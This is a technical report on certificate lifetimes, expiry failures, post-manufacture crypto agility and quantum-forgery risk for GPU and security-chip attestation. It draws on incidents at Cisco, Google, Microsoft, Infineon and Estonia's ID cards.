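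The Trusted Computing Group has a method for TPMs that deals with serious firmware flaws without an expiry date. A TPM can derive a "firmware-limited" endorsement key, whose value changes with the firmware. When the owner replaces flawed firmware, the TPM derives a new key that the old version cannot obtain. The new key's certificate contains a measurement of the firmware, so verifiers can refuse keys that belong to the flawed version. This works as soon as the owner installs the update, whereas an expiry date takes effect at a time the maker had to guess in advance. The method does not help if an attacker has the secret from which the TPM's permanent bootloader derives these keys.

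An end date could also retire a weak algorithm. A maker that expected ECDSA to be safe until 2035 could set its ECDSA certificates to expire that year. But it would have to predict this when it built the chip, perhaps ten years in advance. Verifiers can make the same decision later, with better information, by refusing all ECDSA signatures after a date they choose. Expiry, however, works by default for customers who never set such a policy.

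Expiry protects less if the CA also used the weak algorithm, because an attacker who can forge the CA's signature can write a new certificate with a later end date. Verifiers would then have to stop trusting the CA's key. The dates on device certificates therefore help against forgery mainly in mixed chains, where the CA signs with a stronger algorithm than the chip does.

Fixed terms also keep revocation lists short. A revoked certificate has to stay on the list until its end date, after which verifiers would reject it anyway, so a certificate dated 9999 never leaves. Suppose a maker revokes 1,000 chips a year, on average halfway through their ten-year certificates. Entries stay for five years on average, so the list levels off at about 5,000. With 9999 dates, it would reach 20,000 entries after 20 years and keep growing. At about 40 bytes per entry, that is 800 kilobytes instead of 200,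 which is a modest burden for a data centre, and verifiers that query an OCSP server don't need to download the list.

The most persuasive argument for fixed terms is that they make the manufacturer prepare to replace certificates. A company whose certificates expire has to keep records of its chips, protect its CA keys and maintain a tested way of issuing replacements. It would need most of this to move its chips to post-quantum signatures. If its certificates instead last until the year 9999, it may never build any of it, and may find that out only when an algorithm fails. The argument works only if the first renewal comes early, because a 30-year term would leave the work to people who have not yet joined the company.

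All these benefits depend on verifiers enforcing the expiry date. A chip keeps signing after its certificate expires, and its signatures remain mathematically valid. Verification software might ignore end dates because its author left out the check, or because an operator switched it off after old but genuine GPUs began to fail verification. That software would also accept a stolen key whose certificate has expired. An attacker who can turn back the verifier's clock can also get an expired certificate accepted.

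Keeping revocation lists short makes this worse, because the CA may remove a certificate from the list once it expires, assuming that everyone now rejects it. A verifier that checks the list but ignores dates would then accept a stolen key it had previously refused. A maker whose customers ignore end dates should therefore keep revoked certificates on its list after they expire.

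## What happens when a certificate on working hardware expires

When a certificate expires, what the owner of a working chip notices depends on which certificate it is, which time the verifier compares with the certificate's validity dates, and how the verifier's software handles expired certificates. The best-documented failures involve routers, Wi-Fi equipment and television adapters rather than AI accelerators, but their certificate chains work in the same way.

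### One expired certificate breaks the chain

The internet standard by Cooper and colleagues sets out the check as a loop. The verifier starts with a name and public key that it already trusts, usually from a root certificate, and works down towards the device. For each certificate, it checks the signature with the public key from the level above, confirms that the current time falls between notBefore and notAfter, checks for revocation, and confirms that the issuer's name matches. It then takes the public key from that certificate and moves down a level. A single failure rejects the whole chain, so a chain of n certificates is valid only

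- from the latest of notBefore₁ … notBeforeₙ
- to the earliest of notAfter₁ … notAfterₙ

Validation therefore fails if any intermediate certificate has expired, even if the device certificate doesn't expire until 9999. The loop does not check the root's dates, because the standard treats the root as a trusted key rather than as a link in the chain, though some software checks those dates anyway.

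Cisco's vEdge routers, which connect company branches under the direction of central controllers, failed in this way on 9 May 2023, when a root certificate expired at 06:57 UTC, affecting five models. Cisco's repair guide includes output from a router that lists its own certificate as expired, although that certificate runs to 19 January 2038, the latest date that a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 can express. The problem was reportedly widespread among vEdge customers, according to Futuriom's *Cisco Viptela Customers Deal with SD-WAN "Time Bomb"* (2023).

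Routers that had lost contact with their controllers could keep passing traffic after 06:57 until a timer ran out, but a reboot reset the timer and left the router unable to reconnect, so Cisco told customers not to reboot. To recover a router that had already rebooted, an administrator had to reach it over a separate connection, set its clock back to 5 May, wait for it to reconnect, and then correct the clock and install new software. An expired GPU certificate would probably also affect customers at different times, because those with a session already running would notice nothing until their software next requested an attestation from the GPU.

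### Signing time, current time and policy

Cooper and colleagues require software to check a certificate against the current time but also allow it to check against a past time. Checking against a past time makes sense for firmware, because a signature made while the signer's certificate was valid is still genuine after the certificate expires. Many software-signing systems therefore attach a timestamp, signed by a third party, to show when the signature was made.

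Some of Cisco's older Wi-Fi access points checked whether the certificate for their firmware signatures was valid on the current date. That certificate ran from 4 December 2012 to 4 December 2022. After it expired, the access points could reject any image Cisco had built in those ten years and get stuck downloading it repeatedly.

Checking whether a certificate was valid at the time of signing would not help with a chip's own expired certificate, because the chip signs a fresh nonce at every attestation and the signing time is therefore the current time. It could help with the CA's certificate. A verifier could accept an expired CA certificate if it was valid on the day the CA signed the chip's certificate. But the usual evidence for that day is the notBefore date, which the CA wrote itself. Anyone who stole the CA's key years later could put an old date on a new certificate. To rule this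 out, the maker would need independent timestamps or a public log of the certificates it had issued.

A verifier can also report an expired certificate and leave the decision to the customer. NVIDIA has moved towards this in its attestation results, which it calls claims. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 combine several checks into one value, which is true only if the chain is intact, leads to NVIDIA, and contains no expired or revoked certificate. A customer cannot tell from a false value whether the GPU is counterfeit or just has an expired certificate. Version 3.0 separately reports the expiry date of the chain behind the GPU's report, the chain's status (valid, expired, invalid or revoked), and the OCSP server's response.

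With this information, a customer could accept an expired chain for 30 days while the OCSP server still returns "good", but reject a revoked one immediately. Monitoring software could also warn the customer a year before the expiry date. Version 3.0 still includes the overall result, and a customer whose software reads only that result lets NVIDIA decide whether to accept a chain.

Customers may not be able to choose to accept an expired certificate when NVIDIA runs the verifier. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, which covers the Python version of its software, NVIDIA's remote service has an error code for an expired certificate and returns errors with an empty claim, so a policy would have nothing to evaluate. Anyone who plans to tolerate expiry should test the remote service first or run the verifier locally.

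### Certificates inside devices

Google's second-generation Chromecast, a television adapter launched in 2015, and its Chromecast Audio stopped working for many users on 9 March 2025. Phones that tried to connect to them showed an "untrusted device" error. Users soon traced the error to an intermediate CA certificate that had expired at 16:44 UTC that day (Thomson, 2025). Google had created this CA to authenticate the devices. The certificate had been valid since 12 March 2015 (Cybersecurity News, 2025), so Google had known the expiry date for ten years.

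The repair took 11 days. Google (2025) announced on 11 March that it had found the cause, began releasing new firmware by 13 March and said the fault was fixed on 17 March. Owners who had factory-reset their devices, a common first step when something breaks, could not set them up again without a new version of Google's phone app, which reached all users on 20 March.

Google could act this quickly because the adapters were online and could still install firmware while their certificate chain was invalid. Cisco's access points lacked this advantage in December 2022 because the expired certificate protected their firmware downloads. A GPU in storage, or in a data centre cut off from the internet, would also miss an automatic update.

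Expired device certificates cause failures more gradually. Cisco gave its Wi-Fi equipment device certificates that lasted ten years from manufacture, and the oldest began to expire in March 2015. According to Cisco Community (2020), a page on the company's support forum, every access point and controller with such a certificate would eventually be affected. The units failed one by one, roughly in the order Cisco had made them, and only when they next tried to connect, whereas the Chromecasts all failed together.

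Cisco released software with a command to ignore the dates on these certificates. The command is off by default and has to stay on as long as the customer uses any device with an expired certificate. If access points had already failed, customers first had to set the controller's clock back so that the access points could join and download the new software. Cisco Community warns against setting the clock to a time before the notBefore dates on newer access points' certificates, because those access points would then fail. The command did not work on some of the earliest controllers because they contained a second certificate, from Airespace, which took precedence and which the fix did not cover.

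Cisco did much the same for a later range of routers. Cisco (2021) describes the routers' factory certificate as immutable and offers no workaround on the device. Instead, newer controller software accepts a genuine certificate even after it expires. This keeps old routers in service, but it also lets stolen keys keep working after their certificates expire.

More Cisco certificates will expire soon. Cisco says most of those on affected Catalyst 9000 network switches expire ten years after manufacture or in 2029, whichever comes first. A notice for Cisco's industrial products gives the last expiry date as 14 May 2029. The shared end date suggests that a CA certificate above them in the chain expires then. Under such a limit, the certificate on a device made in May 2022 lasts seven years instead of ten. Other Catalyst certificates expire in 2099, although a software defect makes some of those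 switches display an earlier date.

Cisco advises customers with affected switches to install a different certificate from a CA of their choice. That is enough for owners to log in securely to their own switches, but someone renting a GPU needs the maker's certificate.

Makers can replace device certificates in the field if they have built a way to do it. RUCKUS, another maker of Wi-Fi equipment, publishes a procedure for replacing them on access points made in November 2016 or earlier. An access point with an expired certificate cannot join RUCKUS's SmartZone controller until the customer replaces the certificate or the administrator switches off the check. If the check is off, the access point joins and the controller shows an alert.

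### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates in 2026

Secure Boot is a PC feature that allows only trusted software to run before the operating system. The PC's firmware keeps a list of certificates whose keys may sign such software, and another list of software it must refuse. Almost every Windows PC relied on the same three Microsoft certificates from 2011. The certificate for updates to the two lists expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October (Microsoft, 2025).

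Five days after the last expiry date, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reported that PCs without the replacement certificates still booted but no longer received patches for the boot process. Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) reported the same a week later. The PCs' firmware still accepts old boot loaders, whereas Cisco's access points rejected old images.

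Microsoft signs new boot components with keys from 2023, and a PC without the matching certificates cannot accept them. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), such a PC still gets ordinary Windows updates but cannot install fixes for newly discovered boot flaws or add vulnerable boot software to its list of blocked programs.

So far, installing the replacement certificates has caused more visible trouble than the expiry. Windows Latest (2026) reported that HP's April 2026 firmware updates left some business laptops and workstations unable to boot, while others repeatedly prompted for a disk-encryption recovery key, when applying the new certificates. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reports that in July Microsoft blocked the certificate update on some PCs where it was failing. Some PCs need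 new firmware from their manufacturer before they can install the certificates, and Microsoft cautions that manufacturers may provide it only for models they still support.

Secure Boot also checks option ROMs, the start-up code on add-in cards such as GPUs. A card whose code is signed only with the 2023 key may not initialise properly in an older server that never received the new certificate. Microsoft now has a separate certificate for option ROMs, so an administrator can trust cards without also trusting every third-party boot loader Microsoft has signed.

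Microsoft's next deadlines are 17 May and 19 June 2027, when the certificates that Windows uses to recognise genuine update servers expire, according to *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (Microsoft, 2026). A machine that misses the certificate change could lose its connection to the update service, which it would need to receive the fix.

### Certificates on the maker's servers

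Intel had a much easier task in May 2025, when it had to replace an expiring certificate. Its processors can run protected programs and virtual machines, and verifiers check a processor's firmware against a signed list of the versions Intel considers up to date. The certificate for that signature, the TCB (trusted computing base) signing certificate, was valid from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2025. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, a thread on Intel's support forum, Kimura (2025) asked whether the company would renew it in time. An Intel moderator replied that it had issued a new certificate that day, and Kimura confirmed that his company's attestation service still worked.

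Intel did not have to change any processors, because verifiers download the list and its certificate from Intel's servers. Kimura also asked which date applies if the certificate expires before the list is due for renewal. Under the standard date check, the earlier date applies. Successful renewals like this attract little attention, so published incidents probably make expiry look more disruptive than it usually is.

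An NVIDIA GPU depends on several certificates. NVIDIA can replace the ones for its reference files on its own servers, and can distribute a new root certificate with its verification software. The GPU's own certificate is harder to replace, but NVIDIA can often restore a valid chain without changing anything on the chip.

### A new certificate for the same key

If a CA certificate's dates are the only problem, the CA above it can sign a new certificate with the same name and public key but later dates. Suppose a maker's issuing CA signed a chip's device certificate in 2030, and the CA's own certificate expires in 2043. In 2042, the maker's root signs a replacement for the CA's certificate that is valid until 2060. The 2030 signature still verifies with the replacement because the CA's public key has not changed.

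To replace an expired intermediate certificate, the maker needs the root's private key but not the issuing CA's, which it may have destroyed after certifying its last chip. It also has to get the replacement to verifiers, since the chip may keep sending the old certificate. Some verification software searches for any valid chain, while other software accepts only the certificates it receives. NVIDIA's Python tool expects exactly five certificates from the GPU. It already substitutes its own copy of the root, so NVIDIA could presumably make it substitute an intermediate too.

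Cisco may have used this method for the vEdge routers. Its new software included updated certificates, and the routers' own certificates were valid until 2038, so a new CA certificate for the old key would have been enough.

In cross-signing, a different CA signs a certificate for the existing name and key, which gives the same device certificate two possible chains:

- old root → issuing CA → chip
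- new root → issuing CA (same key) → chip

A maker can use cross-signing when its root is about to expire or when it has destroyed the root's private key, which Richardson reports some owners do. Verifiers that trust the new root then accept chips certified years before that root existed. Before the old root expires, it can also sign the new root's key, which lets verifiers that trust only the old root accept newer chips for a while.

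The same approach works for an expired device certificate. The maker can copy the chip's public key from the old certificate into a new one and sign it, without contacting the chip. But the maker is then vouching again for a chip whose private key someone may have extracted in the meantime, so it needs to check its records of thefts and security flaws first.

None of these repairs helps if the algorithm has failed. If a quantum attacker had the issuing CA's private ECDSA key, they could still certify any number of fake chips after the CA's certificate was reissued for the same key. Cross-signing from a post-quantum root protects only the signature on the issuing CA's certificate. The CA's signature on the device certificate would still be ECDSA, as would the chip's signature on each attestation. The maker could replace the CA's signature by setting up a post-quantum CA to certify the chip's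 existing key, but the chip itself would need a new key to sign attestations with a post-quantum algorithm.

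## What can be changed after a chip is made and what cannot

Whether a chip can switch to a different kind of key depends on how much of its cryptography the designers left open to change.

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace algorithms in everything from protocols to hardware while keeping systems secure and running. A computing system therefore has to be able to adopt a new algorithm and stop using the old one. A chip that can sign with ML-DSA but still boots firmware with only an ECDSA signature meets the first requirement but not the second.

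Past replacements of cryptographic algorithms have been slow. NIST standardised the AES cipher in 2001 to replace Triple DES, but did not fully disallow Triple DES until 2024. Researchers found in 2005 that the hash function SHA-1 was weaker than its designers intended, and NIST recommends that users stop using it completely by the end of 2030. Both periods are longer than the working life of most accelerators, so many chips will be installed and retired during a single transition.

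### Which parts can change

Barker and colleagues point out that nobody can alter the functions built into an integrated circuit. This protects those functions from attackers, but fixing a design error or adopting a new algorithm may require a new chip. Other parts of a chip's identity system are easier to change.

| Part | What a change needs | Who can make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device seed | In fuses: blank spare fuses and code that uses them. In rewritable memory: a reset command | Maker; in a TPM, the computer's start-up firmware |
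| ROM code | A new version of the chip, or a patch mechanism built in from the start | Maker |
| Cryptographic circuits | A new version of the chip | Maker |
| Fused hashes of firmware-signing keys | A spare key or blank slot, and a way to revoke the old key | Maker, usually with the owner's help |
| Updatable firmware | A new image with a signature that the ROM accepts | Maker signs it; owner installs it |
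| Certificates | A new CA signature, and a way to deliver it to the chip or the verifier | Maker's CA; the owner's CA for the owner-level identity |
| Verifier software | An ordinary software update | Customer, or the company that runs the verification service |

If a chip lacks a dedicated circuit for an algorithm, firmware can sometimes run the algorithm on the chip's own processor instead. This is slower, but the firmware may be able to use circuits designed for something else. ML-DSA, for example, relies heavily on hash functions from the SHA-3 family, so a SHA-3 circuit would speed it up, but one for the older SHA-2 family would not. Barker and colleagues would like future algorithms to share more of these building blocks, because a chip has room for only so many circuits. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are an exception to the table because their owners can reconfigure the circuits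 after delivery.

Verifier software is the easiest part to change, but changing it can only exclude a weak algorithm, not give the chip a better one. Barker and colleagues describe computers whose administrators forbid new encryption with Triple DES but still let users decrypt old files with it. Similarly, a customer's verifier could reject new attestations signed with ECDSA but still read old ones in an audit log. Every GPU that can sign only with ECDSA would then fail attestation.

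Before a chip can prove its identity with ML-DSA, code on the chip has to derive the new key, a CA has to certify it, and the verifier has to recognise the algorithm. Deriving the key is often the hardest step to arrange, because it requires code that can use the seed.

### One seed, several algorithms

A chip could store a private key in its fuses instead of a seed, but it would then be tied to one algorithm. An RSA private key, for instance, consists of two large primes and is of no use for ECDSA. A seed is just random bits, and the chip can combine it with a different label for each algorithm:

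- ECDSA key = KeyGen_ECDSA(KDF(seed, "ECDSA"))
- ML-DSA key = KeyGen_ML-DSA(KDF(seed, "ML-DSA"))

KeyGen here is the scheme's usual key-generation procedure, but it uses the output of the key derivation function (KDF) instead of fresh random bits.

The KDF also keeps the ML-DSA key secret if the ECDSA key is broken. Someone with a quantum computer could compute the ECDSA private key from its public key, but could not work back through the KDF to the seed. If the chip stores an ECDSA key instead of a seed, firmware could in principle use that key as the seed for an ML-DSA key, since it is a random-looking number, but anyone who later broke the ECDSA key could then compute the ML-DSA key too.

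TPMs already derive keys from a secret, which the TPM specification, Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), calls a primary seed. To get a key, software sends the TPM a template, a short description of the algorithm, key size and permitted uses. The TPM then computes the key from the template and the seed. strongSwan shows this with a single command that derives a 256-bit elliptic-curve endorsement key. Running the command again gives the same key, and an RSA template gives an RSA key from the same seed. But a TPM whose firmware has no code for ML-DSA will reject an ML-DSA template.

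A TPM can also replace its seed, because it keeps the seed in rewritable memory. The command TPM2_ChangeEPS overwrites the endorsement seed, and the reference code in Trusted Computing Group (2014) takes the new seed from the TPM's random-number generator. According to *tpm2_changeeps*, the tpm2-tools manual page for an open-source version of the command, the TPM loses all the keys it holds under the old seed. It cannot recompute them, because every template now produces a different key.

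This destroys the TPM's earlier identities for good. The maker's endorsement certificate is still genuine, but it no longer matches any key the TPM can produce. The maker would have to certify a new key, and the TPM can no longer use the old certified key to prove that it is genuine. The command requires platform authorisation, which the computer's start-up firmware normally controls, so ordinary software cannot erase the identity by accident.

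An AI chip cannot replace a fused seed this way, so it is more promising to keep the seed and change the algorithm, if the right code can access the seed.

### When new firmware cannot reach the seed

In Google's profile, the ROM blocks access to the seed before it starts any updatable firmware. Suppose a chip's ROM supports only ECDSA, and the maker later releases firmware that includes ML-DSA. The firmware cannot derive a new device key because it cannot read the seed. It can derive an ML-DSA key from CDI₁, the secret it receives from the ROM, but only an ECDSA key is available to certify it:

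- maker's CA → device key (ECDSA) → firmware key (ECDSA) → new key (ML-DSA)

An attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can bypass the ML-DSA key. They can generate their own ML-DSA key, forge a certificate for it from either of the ECDSA keys higher in the chain, and sign reports that a verifier would accept. As long as verifiers rely on this chain, adding the ML-DSA key gives no protection against quantum computers.

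The maker's CA could instead certify the ML-DSA key directly, if it obtained the public key from the chip while ECDSA signatures were still trustworthy. But CDI₁ changes with every firmware change, so the next update would give the chip a different ML-DSA key. The CA would need new evidence that this key belonged to a genuine chip.

Designers block firmware from reading the seed because firmware is much larger than ROM code and more likely to contain a serious flaw. If a flaw exposes CDI₁, the maker can fix the firmware and the chip will derive a new secret, but if it exposes the seed, the chip's identity is compromised permanently.

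As a compromise, the ROM could compute an extra secret from the seed alone and pass it to the firmware, which would use it only for algorithms that the ROM lacks. A key derived from this secret would survive updates, but a flaw in any version of the firmware could permanently expose it. Graphcore's design makes a similar trade-off, since the security of its identity keys depends on a bootloader that can be changed.

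### Spare keys, selection fuses and ROM patches

Makers can prepare for the loss of a firmware-signing key by giving the chip more than one. Four separate slots for 384-bit key hashes, each with a revocation bit, take 1,540 fuse bits. A single hash of a list of four keys, with the same revocation bits, takes 388. But to use a list, the maker has to generate all four keys before the first chip leaves the factory and keep the spare private keys safe for years. With separate slots, the maker can leave some blank for the hashes of keys generated after the chip is built.

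Blank slots need protection, because anyone who could write a key hash to one could make the chip accept their own firmware. If the chip accepts a new hash only with a signature from the current key, someone who steals that key can fill the slot before the maker does. Revocation bits need protection too, because an attacker who burned all of them would leave the chip with no acceptable firmware, unless the ROM refused to revoke the last key. A key also has to be revoked on each chip separately, so a chip in a warehouse will still accept firmware signed with a stolen key until someone updates it.

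Spare keys protect a chip if one key is stolen, but not if the algorithm they share is broken. A chip with four ECDSA keys can survive the loss of three, but a quantum computer could break all four. The ROM therefore needs a second algorithm and a rule for when to use it.

The rule for which signatures the ROM requires matters as much as the algorithm. If the ROM accepts firmware with either an ECDSA or an ML-DSA signature, an attacker can mount a downgrade attack by ignoring ML-DSA and forging the ECDSA signature, so the chip is no safer than one without ML-DSA. If the ROM requires both signatures, the attacker has to break both schemes. Barker and colleagues describe the same danger in network protocols, where an attacker who can tamper with the negotiation between two computers may get them to choose a weak algorithm.

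A chip can use a fuse to select its signature algorithms. Caliptra 2.0, for example, has a fuse field that selects its post-quantum scheme. A designer could have the ROM accept ECDSA alone until someone burns a fuse, then require ML-DSA as well. Burning the fuse would be irreversible, but an operator might never do it. Someone renting the chip can tell whether the fuse has been burned only if the chip includes the fuse setting in its attestation.

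The ROM has to contain both algorithms from the start, even if one goes unused for years. Barker and colleagues warn that rarely used options can hide bugs and advise developers to remove an algorithm once it is disallowed. A chipmaker cannot remove code from ROM, only prevent the chip from running it.

Some chips also let the maker patch the ROM. The chip compares the address of each instruction with a short list and substitutes a different instruction when it finds a match. Patches stored in fuses have to be small. They might correct a faulty check, but they have no room for code to verify ML-DSA signatures, which takes thousands of bytes. Flash memory has room for a larger patch, but the ROM has to check the patch's signature with the old algorithm, so an attacker who can forge that signature can install a patch too. A malicious patch would be especially dangerous because it could run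 before the chip had checked any other code.

For functions that nobody can update, Barker and colleagues suggest choosing the most conservative version of each algorithm. Their example is secure boot, whose signature scheme has to remain strong for the life of the device. A conservative choice guards against some advances in mathematics, but not against mistakes in a chip's implementation of the algorithm.

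### ROCA: a flaw in millions of security chips

In October 2017 researchers announced a flaw in the code that generated RSA keys in security chips made by the German company Infineon. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) traced the flaw to chips made as early as 2012, including some that had passed formal security certification. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and their conference paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), puts the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more.

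An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes. To find primes faster, Infineon's code considered only numbers of the form

- p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes. For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes and is almost as long as p itself, so p is far less random than it should be. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by a company that worked on Estonia's repair, explains how the researchers used this. Trying every possible a would take about 2²⁵⁴ attempts. But an algorithm due to Don Coppersmith can find p from only about half of its bits, so the researchers could replace M with a smaller number and reduce the search to about 2³⁴ attempts.

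An attacker needed only the public key. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would take 97 days on one processor core and cost $40 to $80. A 2048-bit key would take 140.8 years on one core, or about 51 days on 1,000 cores, and cost $20,000 to $40,000. The chips' random-number generators were sound, and the researchers found no flaw in the elliptic-curve keys that the same library generated.

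### How Estonia repaired its ID cards

Estonians use their national ID cards to log in to government services and make legally binding signatures. The researchers told the country's Information System Authority (RIA) about the flaw on 30 August 2017. According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), the flaw affected around 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. At the prices above, an attacker could have targeted particular people but not the whole population.

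Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year. The chip could not generate 3072-bit RSA keys, and Estonia could not import safe keys from outside because signatures were legally binding only if the cards generated their own keys. But the chip also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, and a software update switched the cards to the P-384 curve. Each renewed card received new keys and certificates.

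Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet. RIA's *Remote updating of Estonian ID card certificates begins today* (2016) describes the system being used to move cards to the stronger SHA-2 hash functions. The country's phone-based identity service had also switched to elliptic curves some years earlier, so most signing software could already handle them. Developers still had to change the card drivers and the tools for encrypting files, and many websites needed updates.

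Mass updating began on 31 October and soon ran into technical problems, partly because the system could not handle so many cards at once. On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. About 18,000 cards were too old to update remotely, so their holders had to visit a service point (ERR News, *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*). By late March 2018, 339,000 people had renewed their cards remotely and 132,000 at service points (RIA, *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night*, 2018).

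RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) puts the final count at 494,000 renewed cards, 95% of those in electronic use. The government revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used online for a year. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

The repair depended on a second, sound algorithm already in the chip. A chip that supports only RSA and elliptic curves could not be repaired this way, because a quantum computer would break both.

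### TPMs and devices without updates

Infineon's TPMs had the same flaw, which undermined attestation on Chromebooks. Chromium's *Trusted Platform Module firmware vulnerability* warns that an attacker could break the key a laptop uses to prove its identity and impersonate the laptop from any other machine. New TPM firmware fixed key generation, but installing it erased everything in the TPM, including the disk-encryption keys, so owners lost any local data they had not backed up. A power cut during the update could also leave the laptop unable to boot until its owner ran a recovery procedure. Google did not initially enable the update on the original Chromebook Pixel, where installation tended to fail just before it finished.

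New firmware did not repair keys that a TPM had already generated. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) told customers to install a Windows update, then install the firmware, and then replace the weak keys in each service that used them. Customers who installed the firmware first could be unable to tell whether a machine had been affected. If a PC's manufacturer released no firmware, Microsoft suggested either moving important work to other machines or generating keys in Windows, which made the keys strong but left them without the TPM's protection.

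The YubiKey 4, a small USB device for logging in and signing, could not be repaired because it does not accept firmware updates, according to Debian's *Security advisory for YubiKey 4* (2017). According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017), the manufacturer fixed the devices it shipped after 6 June 2017 and offered to replace affected older ones. Owners who kept an old device could generate RSA keys on a computer and load them onto it, or use elliptic-curve keys for its smart-card functions.

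SecurityWeek reported that many organisations still relied on Gemalto's discontinued IDPrime.NET smart cards, which also had the flaw. Seven years later, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) examined 78 TPM versions from six manufacturers and described the extent of systematic repairs as unclear.

In 2024 researchers found another flaw in Infineon's code, in its implementation of ECDSA. An attacker with physical possession of a YubiKey and specialised equipment could extract its private keys, including the one that proves the YubiKey is genuine, and use that key to make a convincing fake. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) recommended RSA or Ed25519, another elliptic-curve scheme, for some uses, whereas in 2017 the company had recommended elliptic curves to avoid RSA. The FIDO login standard relies on ECDSA by default, so many users could not easily switch.

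Yubico said it still does not allow firmware updates because they could introduce new vulnerabilities, and this time it did not offer a replacement programme. It reasoned that owners could manage the risk by keeping hold of their YubiKeys and promptly deregistering any they lost. That advice does not work for rented GPUs, because the customer wants protection from the operator, who has physical possession of the chip.

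## When quantum computers could forge signatures, and the official deadlines

A chip that can sign only with ECDSA is safe from quantum forgery until somebody builds a large enough quantum computer, and nobody had announced one by early December 2026. But researchers have sharply cut their estimates of how large the machine must be, and US agencies have set deadlines that fall within the working life of chips now in design.

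### What each key is worth to a forger

Shor's algorithm starts from a public key and breaks one key at a time. Most public keys in a chip's identity system are easy to get, because makers publish their root certificates, a firmware image contains the maker's public key, and a chip sends its own certificate at every attestation. The first quantum computers able to break these keys will probably be scarce, so attackers are likely to begin with the most valuable ones.

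An attacker who has the private key of a maker's root CA can impersonate chips that don't exist. Without owning a GPU, they can generate key pairs on an ordinary computer, sign a full chain of certificates for them, and answer the verifier's nonce with a report containing whatever measurements the verifier expects. An attacker with an issuing CA's key can do the same for that CA's products. They can also copy a real chip's serial number into the fake certificate so that it passes an online revocation check.

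An attacker with the firmware-signing key can run their own code on every chip whose fuses contain the matching hash, if they can get the code onto the chip. A dishonest operator already has that access. Stevens (2026), in *Post-quantum cryptography*, reports a warning from Dell that such code would pass the same checks as the manufacturer's own. That is true of the signature check at boot, but if the chip follows DICE, its certificates would still show a verifier an unknown measurement. To hide it, the attacker would also have to forge the chip's signature or the manufacturer's signature on the list of known good firmware. Attestation doesn't protect owners who never attest their chips.

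Breaking a single device key lets an attacker impersonate only one chip, which is a poor use of a scarce quantum computer. Export control is an exception. If a registry recorded each chip's public key at the time of sale, a forged certificate for a new key would fail the registry check, so a smuggler would have to break the key of every diverted chip. At one hour per key, breaking 1,000 keys would take about six weeks.

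Moving some chips to post-quantum signatures does not protect the rest of a fleet, or even the chips that have moved. Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a talk from the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares encryption with authentication on a network where 99% of devices have moved. About 98% of connections then have post-quantum encryption, because both ends must support it and 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. Authentication is still open to attack, because a forger can pose as any device in the remaining 1%. If a customer's verifier accepts ML-DSA from new GPUs and ECDSA from old ones, the forger will claim to be an old GPU. Stern concludes that almost nothing will solve this except revoking the old credentials or letting them expire.

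### Forged signatures and recorded traffic

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) calls this "harvest now, decrypt later" and argues that it makes migration urgent even though the arrival date of such a computer is uncertain. Data that must stay secret until 2045 is at risk as soon as it crosses a network under elliptic-curve encryption.

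A signature used to authenticate a GPU only has to resist forgery at the moment it is checked. Suppose a customer checks a GPU's ECDSA signature over a fresh nonce in 2028 and then sends the GPU a model. Someone who computes the GPU's private key in 2036 cannot go back and answer the 2028 nonce, so the customer's decision to trust the GPU was sound. But if the customer and the GPU used elliptic curves to agree on a session key, anyone who recorded the session could use a quantum computer to read the model's weights in 2036. Confidential-computing customers therefore have a reason to replace their key exchange before their signatures.

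Signatures that people continue to rely on become unsafe once quantum computers can forge them, even if they were made earlier. A CA may sign a device certificate in 2028 that verifiers still accept in 2038. If forgery is possible by then, verifiers could not tell the certificate from a forgery dated 2028. The same is true of old attestations in an audit log, unless the log's owner can show by other means, such as a published hash, that they existed before forgery became possible. Dell calls this general problem "trust now, forge later". A maker can wait longer to replace signatures than to replace encryption, but only if it will still be able to replace the signatures later.

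### The machine an attacker would need

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Its physical qubits make errors far too often to run Shor's algorithm on a real key, so engineers combine many of them into one more reliable logical qubit. How long a run takes depends largely on the number of Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that need a lot of time and many physical qubits in most error-corrected designs.

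In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the qubit estimate to under a million. Mothukuri and Parizi attribute the reduction to approximate arithmetic and better error correction. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) plots the published estimates by year and fits an exponential decline to them.

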